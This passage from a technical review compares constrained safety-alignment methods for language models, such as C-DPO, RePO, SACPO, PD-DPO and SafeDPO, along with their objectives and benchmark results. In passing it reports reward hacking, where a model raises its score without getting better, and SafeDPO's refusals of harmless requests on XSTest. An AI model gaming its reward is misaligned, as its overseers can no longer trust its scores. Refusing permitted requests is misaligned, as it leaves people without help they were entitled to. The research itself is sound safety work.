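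A model whose average cost is near zero can still give many unsafe responses. Liu and colleagues report that the λ = 0.4 model gave more harmful responses than the λ = 1 model, though they do not give the share for either. If the λ = 0.4 model's costs followed a bell curve with the published mean and standard deviation, 49% of its responses would have a cost above zero. The results of Peng and colleagues suggest a somewhat lower figure. One model they tested had an average cost of −6.92 and gave 77% safe responses, and another had an average of 4.12 and gave 54%. Interpolating between them gives about 63% safe responses at the λ = 0.4 model's average of −0.58. By either estimate, between a third and a half of that model's responses were unsafe.

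In one example that Liu and colleagues print, the models were asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border. The λ = 0.4 model gave instructions, while the λ = 1 model described how to import goods legally. Beaver-v1 also gave instructions, despite its much lower average cost.

These unsafe responses fit under the limit because safe ones offset them, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". Costs can also keep falling after a response is already safe, which makes the problem worse. Refusing one request more emphatically may lower the model's average cost without preventing any harm, and this makes room for a harmful answer to someone else. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, so adding innocent questions lowers it even if the model answers every dangerous question as before.

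Offsetting affects training as well as measurement. Once the average is below the limit, C-DPO lowers λ and so puts less weight on harm, however many responses are still unsafe. Safe RLHF uses the same kind of rule. Peng and colleagues ran it on prompts for which the starting model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and training therefore did not improve safety any further.

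### Ways to limit more than the average

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. It replaces the cost with $\max(c, 0)$, so that a safe response counts as zero however low its cost:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),\,0)\big]$$

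In each batch, safe responses push the policy only towards helpfulness, while unsafe ones push it towards a balance of helpfulness and lower cost. The weight λ never falls, and it grows with the average violation until it reaches a cap. Peng and colleagues prove that if λ could grow without limit, the problem would be equivalent to the one with a per-response constraint. With a cap, the penalty for an unsafe response is finite, so the policy still produces some unsafe responses.

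They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a DPO-based method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps:

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% |
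| Llama-3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% |

The clearest evidence for the offsetting problem comes from a run in which the starting model's average cost was close to zero. After training, about a third of Safe RLHF's responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few of RePO's. GPT-4o rated 72.03% of responses from the Alpaca-7B version of RePO as safe, compared with 51.16% for Safe RLHF.

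RePO uses reinforcement learning and ran on eight large graphics processors, so it does not offer the reduction in computing that motivated C-DPO. But C-DPO could use RePO's idea and rank stored responses by $r - \lambda\max(c,0)$. Helpfulness alone would then determine the ranking of two safe responses. Peng and colleagues did not test this version.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with a different weakness, the uncertainty in the measured average. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It then trains under a pessimistic constraint, adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. Finally, it tests the model on $m$ held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

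$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the measured average, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a value from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. This keeps the chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit to at most $\delta$, if the sample is large enough for the average to be roughly normally distributed.

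In 30 trials with a limit of 0 and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. That is consistent with the guarantee, although 30 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. Chittepu and colleagues also tested five limits from 0 to −12, with one run at each. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

The same kind of test could be run after C-DPO training, without changing the training itself. With the cautious standard error of 0.37, the λ = 0.4 model would pass at 90% confidence, where its upper bound is about −0.10, and narrowly fail at 95%, where the bound is about 0.03.

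HC-RLHF still limits only the average cost, so low-cost responses can offset harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. They trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to make zero the boundary between the two. As a result, a cost of zero need not correspond to what annotators would call safe, even though the bound is statistically sound.

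A model can also meet a limit on average harm while doing badly in one category, for example by handling questions about violence well but questions about privacy badly. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each harm category its own safety margin within DPO. The margin tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once it has caught up. In tests with two language models and six competing methods, Cat-DPO improved overall helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories. Separate margins keep good results in one category from offsetting bad ones in another, though they may not prevent this within a category.

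Two of C-DPO's authors, Zheng and Liu, plan to limit the harm in the worst responses directly. Their project, described in Tulane University's *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding*, would use conditional value-at-risk, the average harm of the worst responses, such as the worst 10%. Very safe responses fall outside that group, so they cannot offset the harmful ones. Zheng and Liu also plan to train several policies with different tolerance for risk and combine them to suit the user. The project's only listed publication so far, presented at ICLR in April 2026, is about reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better.

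### Why use an average at all

The main advantage of constraining the average, and the reason Dai and colleagues chose it, is that ordinary training methods can handle it. A standard language model cannot strictly satisfy the per-response constraint, because it gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. The duality argument behind C-DPO also needs a policy that is strictly below the limit. Such a policy is easy to find for an average, but the per-response constraint requires the average of $\max(c,0)$ to be zero, and that average can never be below zero. Peng and colleagues therefore use a growing penalty instead of an ordinary multiplier.

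Stricter constraints can also make a model less useful. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDPO*, report near-perfect safety from a per-response constraint, but with "conservativeness" as the trade-off. If the constraint instead applies to average harm, developers can choose how much usefulness to give up for safety by changing one number.

Lowering the limit on average cost does reduce the share of responses that can be unsafe. If no response can have a cost below $-B$, then an average cost of $-m$ means at most $1 - m/B$ of responses are unsafe. With a limit of 0 the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. With an average of −10 and a minimum of −30 it is 67%. Actual results are usually much better than this worst case. Among the eight models in the table from Peng and colleagues, a lower average cost almost always came with a larger share of safe responses, and all three models with averages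 below −12 gave safe responses more than 90% of the time.

The λ = 1 model gives an idea of how much reward C-DPO would lose under a stricter limit on harm. Its reward was 1.36 points lower than the λ = 0.4 model's, and its average cost was 8.89 lower. The two estimation methods above suggest that this cut the share of unsafe responses to about a fifth. A developer who wanted that result from the adaptive algorithm could set the limit near −9 instead of 0.

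## Later methods that do without separate reward and cost models

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that C-DPO "still requires pretraining reward and cost functions", but they cite research in which an explicit reward model improved DPO's results.

C-DPO uses the reward and cost models to rank stored pairs by the combined score, because no annotator has ranked them that way, and to measure the cost that determines the next λ. A method without these models must either rank responses and set λ in another way or use a different constraint that requires neither step.

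### Training for helpfulness first and safety second

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, found a way to avoid ranking by the combined score. Their method, SACPO, uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The best policy for a given λ, which C-DPO looks for in every round, can therefore be written as

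$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\,\pi_r(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,c(x,y)\Big)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward alone and $Y(x)$ is a normalising constant. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness rankings approximates $\pi_r$. The formula then has the form of another DPO solution, with $\pi_r$ as the reference policy, low cost as the goal and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. So SACPO runs DPO on the helpfulness rankings, and then runs it again on the harmlessness rankings, starting from the resulting model.

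In the earlier two-response example, helpfulness training gives the unsafe response A odds of about 20 to 1. With λ = 0.877, safety training divides those odds by about 80, which leaves odds of 1 to 4, the same probability of 0.2 as before.

The two sets of rankings need not cover the same prompts, and each step can use a different algorithm, such as KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Wachi and colleagues criticise C-DPO for lacking this flexibility and for needing both kinds of judgement on every prompt. The second criticism is only partly fair, because C-DPO's scoring models can rate any pair of responses, including pairs that annotators haven't seen.

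In 2024 tests, Wachi and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, as Safe RLHF did. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the starting model's, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for safety. SACPO with DPO in both steps did better than Safe RLHF on both measures. Using KTO for the safety step worked much worse, and the order of the steps sometimes mattered, though in theory it should not have. In tests by Peng and colleagues, however, SACPO gave fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF.

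SACPO has no procedure for finding λ, so Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values. Their bounds on lost helpfulness and excess harm grow exponentially with the error in λ. They considered updating λ as C-DPO does, but rejected this because repeated training takes a lot of computation and measurements of a language model's safety are noisy. Their variant P-SACPO instead trains one model with a deliberately large λ and averages its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model. Developers can change the proportions to shift the balance between helpfulness and safety without more training, but they would still have to measure each mixture to learn whether it meets a given limit.

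### Finding the multiplier before training

CAN, a method from Huang and colleagues, deals with the other problem, choosing λ, by calculating λ before training. In their experiments, they sampled 128 responses from the reference policy for each of 1,000 prompts, and they could reuse the responses' scores for any safety target. CAN therefore generated about twice as many responses as C-DPO does over 15 rounds, but it needs one DPO run instead of 15.

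The main version, MoCAN, keeps both the reward model and the cost model. It samples each pair's label using the Bradley–Terry probability, as the theory requires, whereas C-DPO uses hard labels. A second version, PeCAN, replaces the scoring models with two language models, one trained by DPO on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. As in the derivation of DPO, the helpfulness model's log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the harmlessness model gives the cost in the same way. PeCAN uses these log-ratios to find λ and relabel the pairs, then trains the final model on them, so it trains three models in total, the same number as C-DPO.

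Because of the unknown constants, PeCAN's costs have no meaningful zero, so a developer cannot use them to require a particular level of safety. Huang and colleagues instead require the new policy to be safer than the reference by a chosen margin, which works because the constants cancel when one policy's cost is subtracted from the other's.

Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN at eight safety targets, and the trained models improved by close to the amount predicted from the samples. In the later experiments with CAID, which aimed for larger improvements, the gaps were larger. One possible reason is that the calculation averages exponentials of the scores divided by β, so when β is small, the estimate may depend on only a few of the 128 samples for each prompt. Huang and colleagues did not check whether PeCAN met its targets, because it has no safety model to measure them with.

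### Replacing the reward model with a DPO model

Du, Kong and Srikant proposed PD-DPO in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, which they published in October 2025 and revised in February 2026. They begin with the formula for the best policy at a given λ and solve it for the cost:

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta\log Z_\lambda(x)\Big)$$

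The rankings of harm depend only on the difference between two costs, so the term with $Z_\lambda$ cancels, as it does in DPO. The unknown reward remains, but a model $\pi_r$ trained by DPO on the helpfulness rankings supplies the difference in reward through its log-ratios. For a pair in which $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_s$ the safer one, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s)}\right]\right)$$

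with the prompt left out for brevity. The reference policy appears twice for each response, with opposite signs, so it cancels too:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s)}{\pi_r(y_s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h)}{\pi_r(y_h)}\right]\right)$$

PD-DPO uses the same loss as SACPO's safety step, so the two methods have the same objective for a fixed λ, although Du and colleagues do not point this out. PD-DPO adds a rule for updating λ and a proof about the result.

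In the version covered by the proof, PD-DPO trains a policy, estimates its average cost, updates λ and repeats. Several annotators judge whether each sampled response is safe, and the share who call it unsafe is converted into its cost, with 73% giving a cost of about 1. The theorem bounds both the loss in the objective and the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. Both approach zero as the numbers of rounds, sampled responses and judgements per response grow, provided that the preference data cover the possible responses well enough. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

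Du and colleagues leave the limits of real networks to future work, so the parameterisation gap affects their proof as well as C-DPO's. Their cost estimate is also impractical for clear-cut cases, because the formula gives an infinite cost when every annotator calls a response unsafe.

The PD-DPO experiments used simpler versions of the method. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 and needs no scoring model. On the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from Dai's group, the versions with λ from 2 to 4 did better than SafeDPO, PeCAN and SACPO and about as well as P-SACPO. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, PD-DPO did better than all the other methods tested. Beaver-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF, still scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, but it used more preference data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Beaver-v3 also needed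 eight 80 GB graphics processors, whereas PD-DPO with a fixed λ ran on one with 96 GB.

PD-DPO's advantage over SACPO probably comes from training details. The SACPO model in this test had $\beta/\lambda = 0.025$, the same ratio as PD-DPO with $\lambda = 4$, so the loss was the same, but the learning rate and batch size were different.

Another experiment suggests that the helpfulness model contributes little at this setting. When Du and colleagues trained it on 1% of the helpfulness data (about 270 comparisons), the final model's reward fell only from 0.14 to −0.69, and its average cost improved from −10.60 to −12.12.

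The other version updates λ during training but uses a published cost model to do so, although PD-DPO was meant to remove the cost model. Du and colleagues report that less than an hour of this training greatly improved the model with λ = 2. However, in one of their tables, the adaptive version at its recommended limit has a reward of −9.96 and an average cost of 3.05, both far worse than the fixed λ = 3 model's results on the same test. In the same table, raising the limit from 1.4 to 1.6 changed the reward by 14 points, so the adaptive version seems hard to control.

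### Using safety labels instead of scores

SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, needs neither a reward model nor a cost model because it returns to the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues had set aside. It treats every unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy never gives an unsafe response and ranks the safe ones by helpfulness. This requires the reference policy to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which is plausible because a refusal is usually possible.

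To train towards this policy, SafeDPO needs the helpfulness rankings and a safe or unsafe label for each response. It swaps the chosen and rejected responses if only the chosen one is unsafe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. Everything else stays as it was. C-DPO would do something similar if λ were very large, but cost alone would then determine its rankings:

| Responses in the pair | C-DPO with very large λ chooses | SafeDPO chooses |
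|---|---|---|
| Both safe | the one with the lower cost | the more helpful one |
| One safe, one unsafe | the safe one | the safe one |
| Both unsafe | the one with the lower cost | neither; it drops the pair |

SafeDPO protects helpfulness in the first row, where both answers are acceptable. C-DPO with a large λ would continue to train the model toward ever safer wording there. SafeDPO is at a disadvantage in the last row because it learns nothing from the difference between a mildly harmful response and a dangerous one.

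Hard labels also suit SafeDPO better than C-DPO. They tend to push the losing response's probability towards zero, which conflicts with C-DPO's target policy but is what SafeDPO's constraint requires for unsafe responses.

SafeDPO can also add a safety margin Δ to the loss. With $h = 1$ for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)} - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\right)\right]$$

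The margin, Δ, strengthens the separation between safe and unsafe responses during training. Kim and colleagues prove that it does not change the ideal policy. In their tests, SafeDPO was already very safe with Δ = 0, and Δ = 50 reduced helpfulness.

The cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses to PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts as safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them as safe. Results were similar for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Removing the pairs with an unsafe chosen response, without swapping any, was much less effective.

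Kim and colleagues also asked five people to judge responses to 100 of the test questions:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with a much simpler procedure, but the judges rated both as much less helpful than the starting model. The reward model had scored SafeDPO as more helpful. Kim and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the dataset defining helpfulness differently from their instructions to the judges.

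SafeDPO's strict safety also made it refuse more harmless requests. The XSTest prompt set contains dangerous prompts and innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the innocent questions, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF and 2.4% for SACPO. All of its responses to the dangerous prompts were safe, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF and 86% for SACPO.

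Du and colleagues say that SafeDPO learns inefficiently about cost and that this limits its performance. The inefficiency follows from SafeDPO's design, since it uses safety labels but not the rankings of harm. Their evidence that this limits performance is weaker, because they ran SafeDPO without the extra supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues do first. They left it out so that every method would start from the same model.

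*BSO*, a paper from May 2026, justifies SafeDPO's margin differently. It subtracts a fixed penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response, then derives the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the best policy. Different ways of measuring a model's distance from that ratio give different losses, and the logistic one is SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta = C$.

Subtracting $C$ from the reward of each unsafe response gives C-DPO's combined score, with λ equal to $C$ and a cost of 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones. With this cost, the original helpfulness rankings and the safety labels are enough to train for the combined score, without a reward or cost model. A limit on the average cost would then cap the share of unsafe responses, which is easier to interpret than an average of cost-model scores. Someone would still have to judge new responses to check the limit, and *BSO* does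 not test this approach. The version it tests swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does and adds a moderate penalty, because large penalties made training unstable.

BSO's recommended loss gives extra weight to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, though too much extra weight made both helpfulness and safety collapse. On Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, it achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO. The gain was larger on the 0.5B model. Both models are small, so the advantage may not carry over to large ones.

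### The number of models, and the missing test of C-DPO

Du and colleagues compare the methods by how many models each has to train. The table follows their count and adds BSO and the adaptive version of PD-DPO.

| Method | Models to train | How it sets the weight on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | reward model, cost model, final policy | updates it during training |
| C-DPO | reward model, cost model, final policy | updates it between DPO runs |
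| MoCAN | reward model, cost model, final policy | calculates it before training |
| PeCAN | helpful policy, safe policy, final policy | calculates it before training |
| SACPO | helpful policy, final policy | developer chooses it |
| PD-DPO, fixed λ | helpful policy, final policy | developer chooses it |
| PD-DPO, adaptive | helpful policy, cost model, final policy | updates it during training |
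| SafeDPO | final policy | excludes unsafe responses |
| BSO | final policy | developer chooses the penalty |

Except for SafeDPO, which has a stricter constraint, every method here that trains fewer than three models has the developer set the weight on harm. Meeting a chosen limit on average cost still requires a way to measure cost.

The number of models is a poor guide to memory use, though saving memory is the main reason Du and colleagues give for reducing it. C-DPO's reward and cost models do not have to be in memory while the policy trains, and Liu and colleagues used published models rather than training their own. The number matters more to a developer with a new definition of harm, because no published model exists for it.

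Unlike stored labels, scoring models can also rate responses that no annotator has seen. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, November 2026) still uses them for this. Its method, NEST, has the model write 50 responses to each prompt and scores them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. It usually pairs a helpful, clearly harmless response with the most harmful one, then runs DPO on the pairs. Compared with DPO on human-ranked pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, NEST reduced the share of harmful responses from 66.3% to 58.1% for Alpaca-7B and from 7.6% to 3.5% for Vicuna-7B. For Mistral-7B, both shares were below 0.2%. C-DPO could do something similar with the responses it already generates to measure cost.

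Better pairs did not make the safety training last. After further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the harmful share for Vicuna-7B rose to 45.8% with NEST and 48.5% without it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes research consistent with this result, which found that DPO teaches a model to bypass harmful behaviour without removing it. C-DPO uses the same kind of training, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether its effect survives further fine-tuning.

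Most of these later papers discuss C-DPO, but none includes it in its experiments. Wachi and colleagues compared SACPO with Safe RLHF, and Huang and colleagues added plain DPO. The tests of PD-DPO, SafeDPO and BSO also included SACPO.

The closest evidence for C-DPO's general approach comes from MoCAN and CAID, which also train with DPO on a combination of reward and cost but differ from C-DPO in how they label pairs or update λ. The published scores do not allow an indirect comparison between C-DPO and the later methods, because most of the later experiments started from Alpaca-7B and used PKU-SafeRLHF, while C-DPO started from its own fine-tuned Llama-2 and used BeaverTails.
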